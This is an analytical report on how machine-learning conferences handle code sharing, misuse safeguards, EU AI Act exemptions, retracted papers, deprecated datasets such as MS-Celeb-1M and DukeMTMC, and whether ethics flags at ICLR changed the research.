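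Code sharing did not grow over the four conferences. On average, 45.9% of submissions claimed to link to code. If these authors overstated as often as those at NeurIPS in 2019, the true figure was about 33%. Of the submissions with a new dataset, 28.9% offered no way to download it. Nearly one in 11 neither shared the data nor described how the authors had collected it, and the conferences accepted 28.9% of those. Authors could satisfy the checklist rule by truthfully answering "no", but the NeurIPS datasets track can now reject the same submission before review.

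*Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research* (2026) examined medical papers that cited either of two reporting guidelines for models that predict illness. In 2025, authors shared code in 30 of 101 papers (29.7%) citing the newer guideline, which covers AI, and in 42 of 356 papers (11.8%) citing the older one. Because both figures are from the same year, a general trend over time cannot explain the gap. But authors choose which guideline to cite, and those who cite the newer one may come from fields where sharing code is already normal.

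### A possible reversal

Code sharing may now be falling. Hicsonmez and colleagues studied papers accepted from 2021 to 2025 at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and two computer vision conferences, CVPR and ICCV. The proportion with public code fell at all five in 2025, and had been falling since 2023 at CVPR and ICLR. Over the same period, a growing share of papers were on experimental topics, where one would expect more code.

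Some of the fall in 2025 could be temporary. The researchers collected their citation data in January 2026, weeks after NeurIPS 2025, and if they checked for code around then, some authors had had little time to post it. That would not explain why the decline began in 2023. Companies may also have become more secretive, but the researchers did not test this.

It is also uncertain how many papers share their code. Hicsonmez and colleagues put the figure at 40% to 50%, depending on the conference. Coakley and colleagues found 69% for 2024, but they looked only at experimental papers and counted any whose text mentions a link to its code, whether or not the link works. *Paper2Code* (2025) found 19.5% at three conferences in the same year, counting only papers with a link to the code-hosting site GitHub in the abstract. The studies also cover different conferences, so their figures can show trends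 within each study but should not be compared between studies.

A paper's code link may lead to an empty page. Hicsonmez and colleagues say it is easy to find repositories still marked "code coming soon" more than a year later. They want conferences to check, by the opening day, that each link leads to the expected software. A program could do most of the checking.

### Whether shared code makes results more reliable

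The most direct evidence comes from a small study, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues, 2024). The researchers tried to reproduce 30 highly cited AI papers, using the original materials where they could. They fully or partly reproduced 6 of the 7 papers that shared both code and data (86%), compared with 5 of the 15 that shared only data (33%). If code made no difference, a gap at least this wide would still appear by chance about 6% of the time. Authors who share code may also be more careful in other ways.

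The quality of the code's documentation did not affect whether the team succeeded, as long as the code was available, but the quality of the data's documentation did. This gives some support to NeurIPS's decision to set its strictest documentation rules for datasets.

Coakley and colleagues used these two percentages to estimate that the share of AI papers that others could reproduce rose from 28% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. In 2024, 64% of experimental papers had open code and data, and another 27% had only open data, so the estimate is 0.64 × 86% + 0.27 × 33%, or about 64%. Nobody reproduced those thousands of papers, and the estimate rose because more papers linked to code. It is also subject to all the uncertainty of the two percentages, which come from a study of 22 papers.

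Code is neither necessary nor sufficient for reproducing a paper's results. Pineau and colleagues recount that Edward Raff tried to rebuild the methods in 255 papers without looking at the authors' code and succeeded with 63.5%. His success rate was 85% when the authors helped and 4% when they did not reply, though authors who trusted their results may have been more willing to help. In an older study that Coakley and colleagues cite, researchers tried to run the code from 601 computer science papers and succeeded with only 48.3%.

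### Why authors accept this rule more readily than impact statements

NeurIPS has never required authors to release code, but about three-quarters of papers had code in the first year of its code policy. By contrast, when NeurIPS stopped requiring a separate impact statement in 2021, the share of papers discussing impact fell from 90% to about a third. The two policies differ in many ways, but authors have stronger reasons of their own to share code than to discuss impact.

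One reason to release code is recognition. Hicsonmez and colleagues found that papers with public code had, on average, more than twice as many citations as papers without it. Some of that gap is probably because well-funded groups, and researchers whose methods are easy to use, are more likely to share code. Still, researchers who want others to build on their methods have a reason to make them easy to run. Nobody has shown that writing a good impact statement brings a similar benefit.

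Some reviewers also use the code submitted with papers. In the 2019 NeurIPS survey, reviewers reported 5,298 times that a paper came with code. They had looked at the code in 2,255 of those cases and found it useful in 1,315. At the language conferences that Magnusson and colleagues studied, reviewers rated papers with code 0.3 points higher for reproducibility on a five-point scale, the largest difference for any checklist item. However, acceptance rates at those conferences were nearly the same with or without code.

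Reviewers can also check whether code exists much more easily than whether authors thought hard about harm, because opening a link requires no knowledge of ethics.

In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) collected 3,214 checklists from EMNLP 2025, a language-technology conference. Main-track authors answered "yes" more often to questions about reproducibility than to those about ethics, partly because several of the ethics questions concern human annotators and many papers have none. By the researchers' count, 53% of main-track authors dismissed the potential risks of their work. Of those who answered "no" to the question about risks, about one in six gave no explanation.

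Authors were sometimes careless with the technical questions too, and contradicted themselves in 15.5% of the 1,809 main-track checklists. For example, some said that they had used no data or software and then that they had documented it. If the form disabled questions that an earlier answer had made irrelevant, as Jinnath and Zhao suggest, it would prevent contradictions but not false answers.

### When openness makes misuse easier

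Code policies are popular because they help researchers check and build on each other's work, but the same access can enable misuse. Suppose a group trains a model that imitates anyone's voice from a short recording. If the group publishes its weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, other researchers can verify the results and improve on them. Fraudsters can also run the model on their own computers, and the group cannot take back the copies. The group would still fully meet expectations for openness, while a more cautious group that kept the weights private might get fewer citations and face harder questions from reviewers.

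In its code of ethics, NeurIPS asks researchers to make accessible the code, weights and settings that outsiders need to examine a system. But they should release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards that allow controlled use, such as requiring users to agree to a code of conduct.

The paper checklist has a matching question on safeguards. In recent versions, authors state whether they have described safeguards for responsibly releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse, such as language models, image generators or datasets scraped from the internet. They can answer "n/a" if their paper poses no such risk. Suitable safeguards include usage guidelines, restricted access and filters that block unsafe output. NeurIPS acknowledges that effective safeguards are hard to provide and asks authors to make an honest effort.

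This question gives cautious authors an official reason to hold something back. They can answer "no" on open code, explain the danger, and offer reviewers another way to check the work. It does little to restrain careless authors, because authors decide for themselves whether their model is high-risk, and NeurIPS asks them to describe a safeguard but not to show that it works. A code of conduct may deter an honest user, but authors have no practical way to enforce it once someone has downloaded the weights. Reviewers can object or flag the paper for ethics review, but only if they notice the risk.

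NeurIPS lets authors in its datasets track restrict access to data in rare cases, for ethical or public-interest reasons, if reviewers can get access through an established and efficient process. Its examples of papers that may need ethics review include one with a dataset that tests child-safety protections but lacks proper access controls. ACL Rolling Review suggests that authors who discuss risks cite earlier work on ways to reduce them, such as restricting the release of models or publishing defences along with attacks.

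Conferences could also check a result without requiring the materials behind it to be published. NeurIPS reviewers must already keep submitted code confidential, and Magnusson and colleagues recommend that conferences make private submission easier for authors who cannot release their code. Private submission would suit a company protecting a trade secret, but it is less suitable for a dangerous model because conferences do not vet their thousands of reviewers for security.

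Hicsonmez and colleagues propose a check that requires neither the full code nor the model. Authors would submit the automatic logs of their experiments, the system's outputs, and the short program that calculates the scores. Reviewers would compare the logs with the paper and rerun the calculation. Five experienced reviewers tried rerunning the calculation on two examples, taking about 5 minutes for a short program and 45 minutes to an hour for a longer one. The check would catch mistakes in calculating or reporting a score, but a dishonest author could still forge the outputs. For some dangerous systems, the outputs themselves would be too sensitive to share.

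### Publishing a model under the EU AI Act

European law may give authors another reason not to release their systems or models. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans some uses of AI, including some kinds of social scoring. It also places heavy duties on providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and of high-risk systems, including some used in hiring, policing and border control. In *Position*, a legal analysis presented at ICML 2026, Wernick and Meding (2026) argued that researchers who publish a system or model may lose the Act's exemptions for research. They also noted that ICML's own ethics rules require authors to comply with the Act.

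Two exemptions matter most. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service.

Under the Act, a provider can place something on the market without charging for it. Wernick and Meding therefore argue that uploading a model to a sharing site such as GitHub or Hugging Face could count as placing it on the market, which would end the Article 2(8) exemption. Article 2(6) might not help either, since they read it as covering putting a system into service, for instance by using it in the laboratory or supplying it directly to a collaborator, but not offering it to everyone.

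The Act's separate exemption for open-source software does not cover high-risk systems, and it relieves providers of general-purpose models of only some duties. A research group that lost its exemption might have to manage risks and keep documentation throughout the system's life. Fines can reach €15 million for breaking the high-risk rules and €35 million for a prohibited practice.

The argument depends heavily on the phrase "in the course of a commercial activity" in the Act's definition of supplying something on the market. Under EU guidance on product law, whether an activity is commercial depends on the case, including how regularly someone supplies a product and with what intentions. Occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists do not normally count as commercial. A university group that posts one model alongside a paper looks more like these suppliers than like a software company.

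Wernick and Meding prefer a broader reading that includes professional activity. They argue that the Act protects fundamental rights as well as product safety, and that a narrow reading would exempt public bodies. The second argument is not very persuasive, because the Act also applies to anyone who puts a system into service for their own use, commercial or not. Being non-commercial would therefore not by itself exempt a public authority. Their concern is stronger for company laboratories and for universities working with companies, where the line between research and business is harder to draw.

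They also overstate the pressure from conferences when they conclude that authors "are required to publish their AI systems or models". The NeurIPS main track only encourages release, and authors can cite legal risk as a reason for withholding something. The compulsory rules in the datasets track mostly concern datasets and testing tools, many of which are not AI systems.

Under the timetable adopted in 2024, the Act's bans apply from February 2025, its duties for general-purpose models from August 2025 and most other provisions from August 2026. In late 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, that would postpone the duties for high-risk systems. Wernick and Meding report that the Commission also recognised that the research exemptions need guidelines, though mainly because of medical AI.

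Wernick and Meding suggest that, until the law is clearer, researchers could publish a model's weights without an online demonstration, because adding a user interface can turn a model into a regulated "system". Researchers could also state that the release is for scientific research only, or restrict other uses in the licence. None of these steps is certain to work, and a general-purpose model released with a research-only condition would lose its open-source status under the EU AI Act. Wernick and Meding think regulators are unlikely to make universities a priority. They expect the law to affect releases mainly through university and company lawyers, who may advise against releasing a model even when publishing it would be legal.

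## Withdrawing papers and retiring datasets

Some problems come to light only after a conference has accepted a paper or a research group has released a dataset. By then, strangers may have copied the paper, downloaded the data and trained models on it. Researchers and journalists tend to call any attempt to undo this a retraction. Strictly, a retraction is a venue's formal withdrawal of a paper it has already published. Authors, venues and the creators of datasets can also take other steps, which have different effects:

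| Action | Who can take it | Common grounds | What stays online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors withdraw a paper | The authors, at NeurIPS at any point during reviewing | Any, including a flaw or an ethical mistake | Any preprint |
| A venue rejects a paper | Editors or program chairs | Weak science, broken rules or ethics | Any preprint; at NeurIPS, the submission too if the authors opt in within two weeks |
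| A venue retracts a paper | The venue, often after a complaint | Unreliable results, misconduct or lack of consent | Preprints and copies, and often the paper itself with a notice |
| Creators take down a dataset | The people or institution hosting it | Lack of consent, offensive content, age or the end of a grant | Copies, derived datasets and trained models |
| A venue bars the use of a dataset | Editors or program chairs | The creators took it down, or it is out of date | Everything, including earlier papers that used it |

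A venue may also withdraw recognition for reasons unrelated to a paper's content. NeurIPS can revoke publication for a breach of its code of ethics or because no author came to present the paper.

Across the sciences, most retractions have little to do with harm to society. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) matched a database of retractions against peS2o, a collection of scientific papers used to train language models. Of the 12,651 matches, 27% had retraction notices citing errors or unreliable results, 22% fake papers or manipulated peer review, 17% duplicated or manipulated images, and 11% plagiarism. Gracia gives no figure for retractions over lack of consent.

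### A protest against a paper nobody had published

In 2020, Harrisburg University in Pennsylvania announced a paper called "A Deep Neural Network Model to Predict Criminality Using Image Processing". In a press release, the university promised software that could determine from a photograph of someone's face whether the person was a criminal, with 80% accuracy and no racial bias. It said the paper would appear in a book series from Springer, a large scientific publisher.

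The Coalition for Critical Technology wrote an open letter asking Springer to pull the paper and to condemn the use of criminal justice statistics to predict criminality. More than 1,000 researchers and others signed it, according to VentureBeat's *Letter decrying predictive criminality AI research paper passes 1000 signatures*. The coalition argued that such statistics are badly flawed, partly because courts and police treat people of colour more harshly. A model trained on them could therefore learn to predict whom the police arrest instead of who commits crimes.

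Springer tweeted that it would not publish the paper but gave no details, according to MyJoyOnline's *Facial recognition to predict criminals sparks row over AI bias*. Springer later said that peer reviewers had considered the paper and that the publisher had never accepted it. It said the series editor decided to reject the paper on June 16 and told the authors on June 22, according to an update to MIT Technology Review's *AI researchers say scientific publishers help perpetuate racist algorithms* (2020).

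If Springer's account is right, this was an ordinary rejection that became a public dispute because of the university's publicity. Springer did not publish the reviewers' reasons, so outsiders cannot tell whether they objected to the science, the ethics or both, or whether the protest affected the decision. Researchers planning a similar study learned only that this paper was rejected.

The rejection also did not stop the authors from publishing elsewhere. Harrisburg University took down its press release but said the faculty were updating the paper. Other authors have tried again with the same text. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2025) listed a paper that one journal had rejected for AI use and fake references and another had published with hardly any changes.

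### The Linux kernel study

The Linux kernel is the core of a free operating system that runs much of the internet. Anyone can propose a change, known as a patch, and the kernel's maintainers review it before adding it. Two researchers at the University of Minnesota, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, wanted to show that an attacker could hide a new security hole inside a patch that seemed to fix a minor bug. They sent such patches to the maintainers from anonymous email addresses, without telling them about the experiment.

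The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference, accepted the resulting paper for 2021. According to the program committee's later account of what went wrong (IEEE S&P, 2021), all four reviewers recommended acceptance, which put the paper in the top 5% of submissions. One committee member briefly mentioned a possible ethical concern, but nobody followed it up. The committee did not discuss the paper at its meeting because the scores were so good.

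People began to object in November 2020, when the authors tweeted the abstract. The chairs asked the authors to consult their university's institutional review board, which decided that the study was not human subjects research. The conference kept the paper. A group of security engineers and academics, including Linderud and Torres-Arias, wrote to ask the committee to reconsider.

In April 2021, an unrelated project by the same research group revived the argument, and this time the whole committee investigated. It found that the authors had given the review board too little detail about the experiment. It also concluded that they had broken established guidelines for computing research by not respecting the autonomy of the people affected, and by risking putting bugs into critical software when they could have learned as much from a simulated project.

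The committee also found the evidence weak. The researchers had sent five patches. One was unrelated to the paper, and another was a valid fix, which the maintainers accepted. The other three contained bugs, and the maintainers rejected them all, though not necessarily because they had noticed the bugs. The experiment therefore did not show that anyone could get a hidden flaw into the kernel, and the committee called parts of the paper's description misleading.

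The chairs were planning a vote on retraction when the authors withdrew the paper on April 26. In their letter, Wu and Lu (2021) wrote that they did not want to benefit from having experimented on the kernel community without its knowledge or permission, and that they did not want others to copy their method. They did not mention the weak evidence, although the committee would have voted on reliability as well as consent. Because the committee never voted, nobody knows whether either ground would have been enough for retraction.

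Hakkani-Tur and colleagues had argued after NAACL 2021 that review boards are better placed than conferences to judge research on people. In this case, the board approved the study based on an incomplete description, and the conference then relied on that approval. IEEE S&P changed its rules for 2022 and set up a standing ethics committee that could reject a paper regardless of its technical merit and even if a review board had approved the study.

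### Why three datasets came down

A dataset's creators can take it offline without asking any venue. *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2021) compared six well-known cases and found that creators differed widely in what they told the public. Three of these datasets later appeared in NeurIPS submissions.

Tiny Images was a collection of 80 million pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels. Its creators built it automatically by searching for nouns from WordNet, a database of English words. In 2020, Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane showed that it contained racist slurs as labels and many offensive images. The creators withdrew it, explaining that it was too large, and the pictures too small, for people to find and remove everything offensive. They also wrote that such content undermined efforts to make the field inclusive, according to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80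 Million Tiny Images data set*. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) notes that researchers had by then cited the paper describing the dataset more than 1,700 times.

MS-Celeb-1M was Microsoft's collection of photographs for training face recognition. An investigation by Adam Harvey and Jules LaPlace revealed that some of its "celebrities" were private people and that Microsoft had taken the pictures from the internet without consent. Microsoft deleted the dataset in April 2019 and told the *Financial Times* that "the research challenge is over". It never publicly cited the lack of consent as the reason, but it deleted the dataset days after the second of two critical reports.

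DukeMTMC consisted of footage of people on Duke University's campus, filmed by eight cameras in 2014. The university found that the researchers had broken the terms set by its review board, which had not allowed them to film outdoors or to release the footage without protections. One of the creators apologised in the student newspaper, but the dataset's web page simply disappeared, in April 2019 according to Peng, Mathur and Narayanan's *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), though *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) gives the date as June 2.

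Luccioni and colleagues studied six datasets and found that only the creators of Tiny Images explicitly asked researchers to stop using the dataset and delete their copies. Anyone looking for DukeMTMC or MS-Celeb-1M found a dead or empty page and could reasonably have taken it for a technical fault.

### What happened to the copies

Peng and colleagues examined about a fifth of the papers that cited MS-Celeb-1M, DukeMTMC or datasets and models derived from them. They also searched for surviving copies:

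| After the takedown | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | Available on two public sites | No copy found |
| Derived datasets containing original images | 5 | 2 |
| GitHub repositories with models trained on it | 20 | None found |
| Uses in the sampled papers from 2020 | 54 | 73 |

If the sample was representative, researchers used MS-Celeb-1M about 275 times and DukeMTMC about 370 times in papers published in 2020, the year after the takedowns. Peng and colleagues treated their counts as minimums because they could not find every derived dataset.

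Most of this use was through derived datasets. The best known, DukeMTMC-ReID, contains pictures of people cropped from the original videos. Researchers use it to test person re-identification, recognising the same person on different cameras. It was far more popular than the full dataset. In an earlier blog post, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, the same three researchers had counted at least 135 papers published after June 2019 that used the Duke data. At least 116 of them (86%) used a derived dataset. Several had passed peer review at leading conferences, including CVPR and AAAI. The researchers called the removal "only a cosmetic response to ethical concerns".

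That verdict is a little too harsh. Work on some of the papers had probably begun before the takedown. The counts show that researchers kept using the datasets after the takedowns, but not how much the takedowns reduced that use, because nobody knows how many more papers would have used the data if it had stayed up.

Taking down a dataset's page can make misuse easier. Microsoft's licence for MS-Celeb-1M allowed only non-commercial research and prohibited redistributing the dataset or anything derived from it. The licence disappeared along with the page, so people who later found a copy could no longer consult the official terms. Less than two months after Microsoft removed the dataset, someone uploaded it to Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site for researchers.

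Trained models are even harder to recall, because they contain none of the original pictures. Of 21 GitHub repositories that offered models trained on MS-Celeb-1M, 18 had licences allowing commercial use. Peng and colleagues found anecdotal evidence that many developers assume a dataset's licence does not apply to models trained on it, partly because it "would be extremely inconvenient" if it did. When users asked about commercial use of models trained on another non-commercial dataset, representatives of two popular software libraries said it was generally allowed but could not give an official answer.

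There is little recent evidence on whether people still use these datasets. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four GitHub projects using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with the 21 found earlier. But the researchers may have missed some, because GitHub's own search returned nothing and they had to use Google instead. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) calls it "not uncommon" for peer-reviewed papers to use datasets that their creators have retired, but cites earlier studies instead of a new count. Nobody seems to have published a count of papers using the three datasets since 2024.

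### How venues bar a dataset

A venue cannot delete copies of a withdrawn dataset, but it can refuse papers that rely on them. Some of the papers that the NeurIPS program chairs found by keyword search in 2021 used withdrawn datasets, and Bengio and colleagues give Tiny Images, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC as examples. The next year's ethics review chairs, Luccioni and colleagues, added a list of deprecated datasets to the NeurIPS guidelines so that authors and reviewers could look up a dataset's status and problems. NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) specifically states that authors should not use DukeMTMC-ReID, which is derived from DukeMTMC. Naming the derived dataset mattered because most researchers were using the Duke footage in that form.

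The 2026 code of ethics links to a list of deprecated datasets, and under it authors should confirm with a dataset's creators that it is still available. The code prohibits using deprecated datasets, except for audits, but this rule covers only those that "the original author" has taken down. That leaves the decision to the creators. If they ignore a complaint, or have left research and cannot answer, the rule may never apply.

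The wording also leaves the status of derived datasets unclear. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two of the most common test datasets in machine learning, consist of pictures from Tiny Images. Luccioni and colleagues pointed out that both remained in use after Tiny Images was withdrawn, and that nobody had systematically checked datasets related to the withdrawn ones. There may be a good case for keeping CIFAR-10, which has only ten categories, such as cats and lorries. But the people who withdrew Tiny Images did not settle the question, and the NeurIPS rule does not specify who should.

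*Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) proposes letting government agencies, industry groups and public-interest organisations retire benchmarks too, and publish lists of retired ones. They would have to be especially open about their reasons, since a company might want to discredit a test on which its products do badly.

Authors often have a practical reason to keep using a withdrawn dataset. To show that a new method is better, they compare its score with earlier methods' scores on the same data, and reviewers may insist on the comparison. *About Datasets*, Kellenberger's help page for conference authors, says they should generally avoid withdrawn datasets and explain, if necessary, that this limits their comparisons. If there is no other way to make a fair comparison, they may use a withdrawn dataset but must justify it in detail. Reviewers and area chairs break the rules if they demand results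 on one. This protects authors who avoid withdrawn datasets and might otherwise lose out to competitors who use them.

Some venues bar datasets simply because they are old. The editor of the journal *Automated Software Engineering* now desk-rejects papers based on datasets that the editor collected in 2005, because newer data is available. *Retrospective* (2025) describes how researchers kept returning to the same few collections, one from 1981. Unlike the creators of Tiny Images, the editor could both retire the data and enforce the decision.

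### What a withdrawal can still achieve

Retracted papers also continue to be cited. Gracia drew a random sample of 400 papers retracted at least two years earlier and found 397 of them in OpenAlex, a public index of research. Other researchers had cited 212 of the 397 (53%) a year or more after the retraction. The median paper had one such citation, and a single paper accounted for 637 of the 2,210 total. Without that paper, the average would be about four.

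Some researchers may have cited a retracted paper to criticise it. Gracia had an AI model read a small sample of the citations, and the model could confirm 24 of them. None of the 24 mentioned the retraction, and 15 relied on the paper's results. Twenty-four citations are too few for an estimate, and the check failed the standard Gracia had set in advance. Still, the citing researchers could have found the warnings, since OpenAlex marked 392 of the 397 papers as retracted.

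Language models may be trained on retracted papers without the retraction notices. Gracia estimates that the peS2o collection contains about 12,200 retracted papers, roughly a third of those searched for. For 79% of a sample of 145, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. Nobody has measured how often models repeat these papers' claims. In a separate test, Gracia showed five models the original and corrected versions of passages of European law and asked which applied. Without labels, they chose the correct version 53% of the time, close to chance. When each version had its date and a label identifying the correction, the four larger models were right 99% to 100% of the time. The labels made the task easy and the passages were not scientific papers, but the result suggests that a retraction notice is much more useful if it is attached to the paper's text.

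Withdrawing papers and retiring datasets works better for denying researchers credit than for stopping use. Wu and Lu gave up a publication at a leading conference. A researcher who needs acceptance at NeurIPS now has a strong reason to avoid DukeMTMC-ReID. These measures have much less effect on people who don't need a venue's approval. For example, a company that has already downloaded a face recognition model can keep using it.

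Withdrawing a dataset also makes it harder for outsiders to examine data that has shaped systems already in use. *Multimodal datasets* (2021), itself an audit, called closing datasets after such audits "often a step backwards" because it does little to fix the underlying problems. The paper expressed even more concern about large private datasets that nobody outside a company can inspect. The creators of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, repaired theirs instead. They removed more than 600,000 images in potentially offensive categories in 2019 and later blurred the faces of people who appeared incidentally. Such repairs would not help if the people pictured never agreed to be in the dataset. In that case, creators could keep a copy for approved auditors and leave a permanent page with the licence and the reasons for removal. This would make the NeurIPS exception for audits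 more useful.

### Public pressure and fair procedure

Critics can object that withdrawal depends on which work attracts attention. The security conference heard the main complaint about the Linux study in November 2020 and kept the paper. It investigated fully only after a different project angered people five months later. Luccioni and colleagues examined six datasets, all of which had drawn public criticism, often in the press. They deliberately chose prominent cases, so this doesn't prove that creators act only under pressure, but an obscure dataset with the same faults could easily have stayed online.

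One reply is that venues and creators can act more fairly if they publish their reasons and hear the people affected. In its statement on the Linux study, the committee listed the guidelines it applied, the evidence it examined and its own mistakes. A researcher planning another study that deceives software maintainers can work out from the statement what would be unacceptable. Springer's tweet and Microsoft's remark about the research challenge offered no such guidance. For datasets, Luccioni and colleagues propose a standard report that gives the reasons for retiring a dataset, a timetable and a way to appeal. Such a report would also protect researchers who depend on a dataset that its creators withdraw by mistake or merely to avoid embarrassment.

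NeurIPS lets anyone punished under its code of conduct, which covers people's behaviour, appeal in writing to its Ethics and Grievance Committee. Its code of ethics for research has no equivalent provision. An attendee expelled for harassment therefore has a clearer right of appeal than an author whose published paper NeurIPS revokes.

Written reasons and appeals make a decision fairer once a case is open, but they don't determine which cases are opened. Routine keyword searches of submissions for deprecated datasets have more effect on that, although a dataset is more likely to be listed as deprecated if someone has complained about it.

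## Testing whether ethics review changed the research itself

By the time a venue withdraws a paper or bars a dataset, the research is long finished. The people who introduced impact statements and ethics review hoped to act sooner, by getting researchers to work differently. They could claim success if authors wrote about harm, revised their papers, changed their methods or release plans, or chose different projects. Each claim needs its own evidence:

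| Claimed effect | What to examine | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Authors write about harm | The text of papers | Papers from a year or venue without the rule |
| Authors revise a paper | The submitted and later versions | Revisions to similar papers that nobody flagged |
| Authors change methods or release plans | Data, experiments and released files in both versions | The same changes in similar unflagged papers |
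| Authors choose different projects | Researchers' work over several years | Similar researchers who had no ethics review |

Venues can get authors to write impact statements, as NeurIPS did for 90% of papers when it required them in 2020. Venues can also get authors to revise, at least when acceptance depends on it. But authors can do both without changing their experiments.

Comparing flagged papers with similar unflagged ones matters because authors revise rejected papers whatever the reviewers said about ethics, adding tests, switching to newer data and tidying up their code. Suppose that 17% of flagged papers gain a new safeguard before their next appearance. Flags look effective if only 5% of similar unflagged papers gain one, but useless if 17% of those do too. Such comparisons should be possible because flagging depends heavily on who reviews a paper, so some papers with much the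 same problem are not flagged.

### What happened to flagged papers at ICLR

In September 2026, Nishi and colleagues published the most direct test so far. They studied ICLR because it makes all its submissions and reviews public, whereas NeurIPS and ICML release rejected papers only if the authors agree. They collected 47,893 submissions and 185,194 reviews from 2021 to 2026 and searched the reviews for ticked ethics boxes. They found 2,498 flagged papers, all from 2022 or later because the 2021 data did not include flags. Of these papers, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn.

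The researchers then looked for later public versions of the 1,857. Authors often change a paper's title, abstract or list of co-authors, so the team searched the OpenAlex index with several versions of each title, the authors' surnames and distinctive terms from the abstract. The search produced 6,618 candidates, which they narrowed to the 601 best matches. They read each pair of papers and confirmed that 446 pairs described the same project.

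For each pair of versions, the researchers found the ethical concern in the original review and compared the relevant parts. They counted new data, models, evaluations or experimental designs as changes in methods, and new arrangements for consent, oversight, access or release as changes in procedures. If authors had only rewritten their claims or their discussion of harms and limitations, they called the change "mainly rhetorical".

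| Change related to the flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None visible | 217 | 48.7% |
| Mainly rhetorical | 153 | 34.3% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 12.8% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3.1% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1.1% |

Authors left the criticised methods and procedures unchanged in 370 cases (83%) and changed them in 76 (17%). In those 76 cases, some authors removed identifying information, restricted access to data or added safety tests. Others introduced consent or had a review board examine the study.

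Four researchers did the coding and met regularly to keep their standards consistent, but they did not report how often they agreed. They also knew that every paper had been flagged. They could see only what authors wrote down, so a team that deleted sensitive files without reporting it would have counted as making no change.

A larger problem is that many flags are unfounded, and authors who ignore an unfounded flag have done nothing wrong. At NeurIPS in 2021, both ethics reviewers saw no issue in 35% of the papers that had two ethics reviews. If the same share of the 446 papers had nothing to fix, and none of those papers was among the 76, authors made a real change in 76 of about 290 cases, which is still only 26%.

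### What authors said about their revisions

Comparing versions of a paper shows what its authors changed but not why, so Nishi and colleagues looked for reasons in the 25 review histories they had read in full. They had chosen 11 in which the research seemed to have changed, 8 in which it did not, and 6 in which the relevant practice was already in place. Authors often dropped the concessions they had made to reviewers, and several had treated the ethical criticism as a dispute about the conventions of their discipline. In at least one case, the reviewer who pressed the ethical point gave the paper a 6, while those who raised no ethical concern gave it 4 or 5, so its authors had good reason to work on the technical complaints first.

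The researchers also invited 25 authors to half-hour interviews, and three accepted. They worded the invitation neutrally, asking about experiences of reviewing and resubmission. One author said the later version of the paper was "mostly similar", with another table and more metrics, and that peer review served "mostly to filter out papers". Another had rewritten the abstract and introduction but left the methods essentially unchanged, and compared peer review to a coin flip.

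The remaining author accepted several criticisms as fair but called peer review "an editorial process". The team had cut the aspect that reviewers objected to, rewritten the introduction for computer scientists, and recruited 5,000 people to annotate the data again. Nishi and colleagues take the interviews as evidence that authors adapt papers for publication without redirecting their research. Two of the three authors fit that description well, but recruiting 5,000 people is more than editing. The interviews can illustrate how some authors think, but three volunteers are too few to show how common those views are.

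### The papers that disappeared

The 446 papers are 24% of the 1,857 that ICLR rejected or authors withdrew. The result depends more on what happened to the other 1,411 than on any detail of the coding.

If none of the 1,411 missing projects changed, authors changed methods or procedures in 76 of 1,857 cases, or 4%. If authors dropped or changed all the missing projects because of the flag, the share is 1,487 of 1,857, or 80%. Every 10% of the missing projects that authors dropped or changed for that reason adds 7.6 percentage points.

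The true figure is probably far from 80%, because authors give up on rejected papers for many reasons, such as weak results or a student graduating. The search will also have missed some papers whose titles changed. Others had probably not appeared yet, since 1,100 of the 2,498 flagged papers (44%) were submitted to ICLR 2026 and their authors had only a few months to publish elsewhere. Nishi and colleagues acknowledge that authors may have abandoned projects because of a flag, in which case the study would understate the effect. An abandoned project could be an ethics review's biggest success, or a loss if the flag was mistaken, and both would look the same in the data.

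The effect of flags could be smaller than even the 4%, because that figure includes any projects that would have changed anyway. The study has no unflagged papers for comparison, so it cannot show how many of the 76 changes came from the flag.

Researchers could use the same public data to fill part of this gap, by running the same search on unflagged papers that ICLR rejected in the same years with similar scores. If about 24% of those also reappeared, flags probably don't make many authors abandon projects. If many more reappeared, flags might be having that effect. Comparing how the papers changed would take more work, because no reviewer has pointed out a problem to look for in an unflagged paper. To get round this, researchers could choose flagged and unflagged papers that share an obvious feature, such as a dataset of scraped photographs, and compare how often authors added a safeguard.

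The study also leaves out the 641 flagged papers that ICLR accepted, although a venue has the most power over papers it is about to publish. According to ACL's *Ethics FAQ* for its 2021 conference, the ethics committee would check the final version of each conditionally accepted paper. ACL records 28 conditional acceptances for that conference. A study of such papers would probably find many more revisions than Nishi and colleagues did, but perhaps not many more changes in methods, because ethics reviewers mostly ask authors to add text.

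The evidence suggests only that researchers who later publish a flagged and rejected paper usually keep the methods that a reviewer objected to. It is unknown whether flags stop projects or lead researchers to choose safer ones later.

### Effects inside companies and universities

A conference could also change research indirectly, by prompting laboratories to set up their own ethics reviews. Luccioni and colleagues, the NeurIPS ethics review chairs for 2022, wrote that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford had launched such efforts, "citing the NeurIPS ethics review process as an impetus". The chairs did not name the programmes or link to any document, and the three organisations' own publications give the claim little support.

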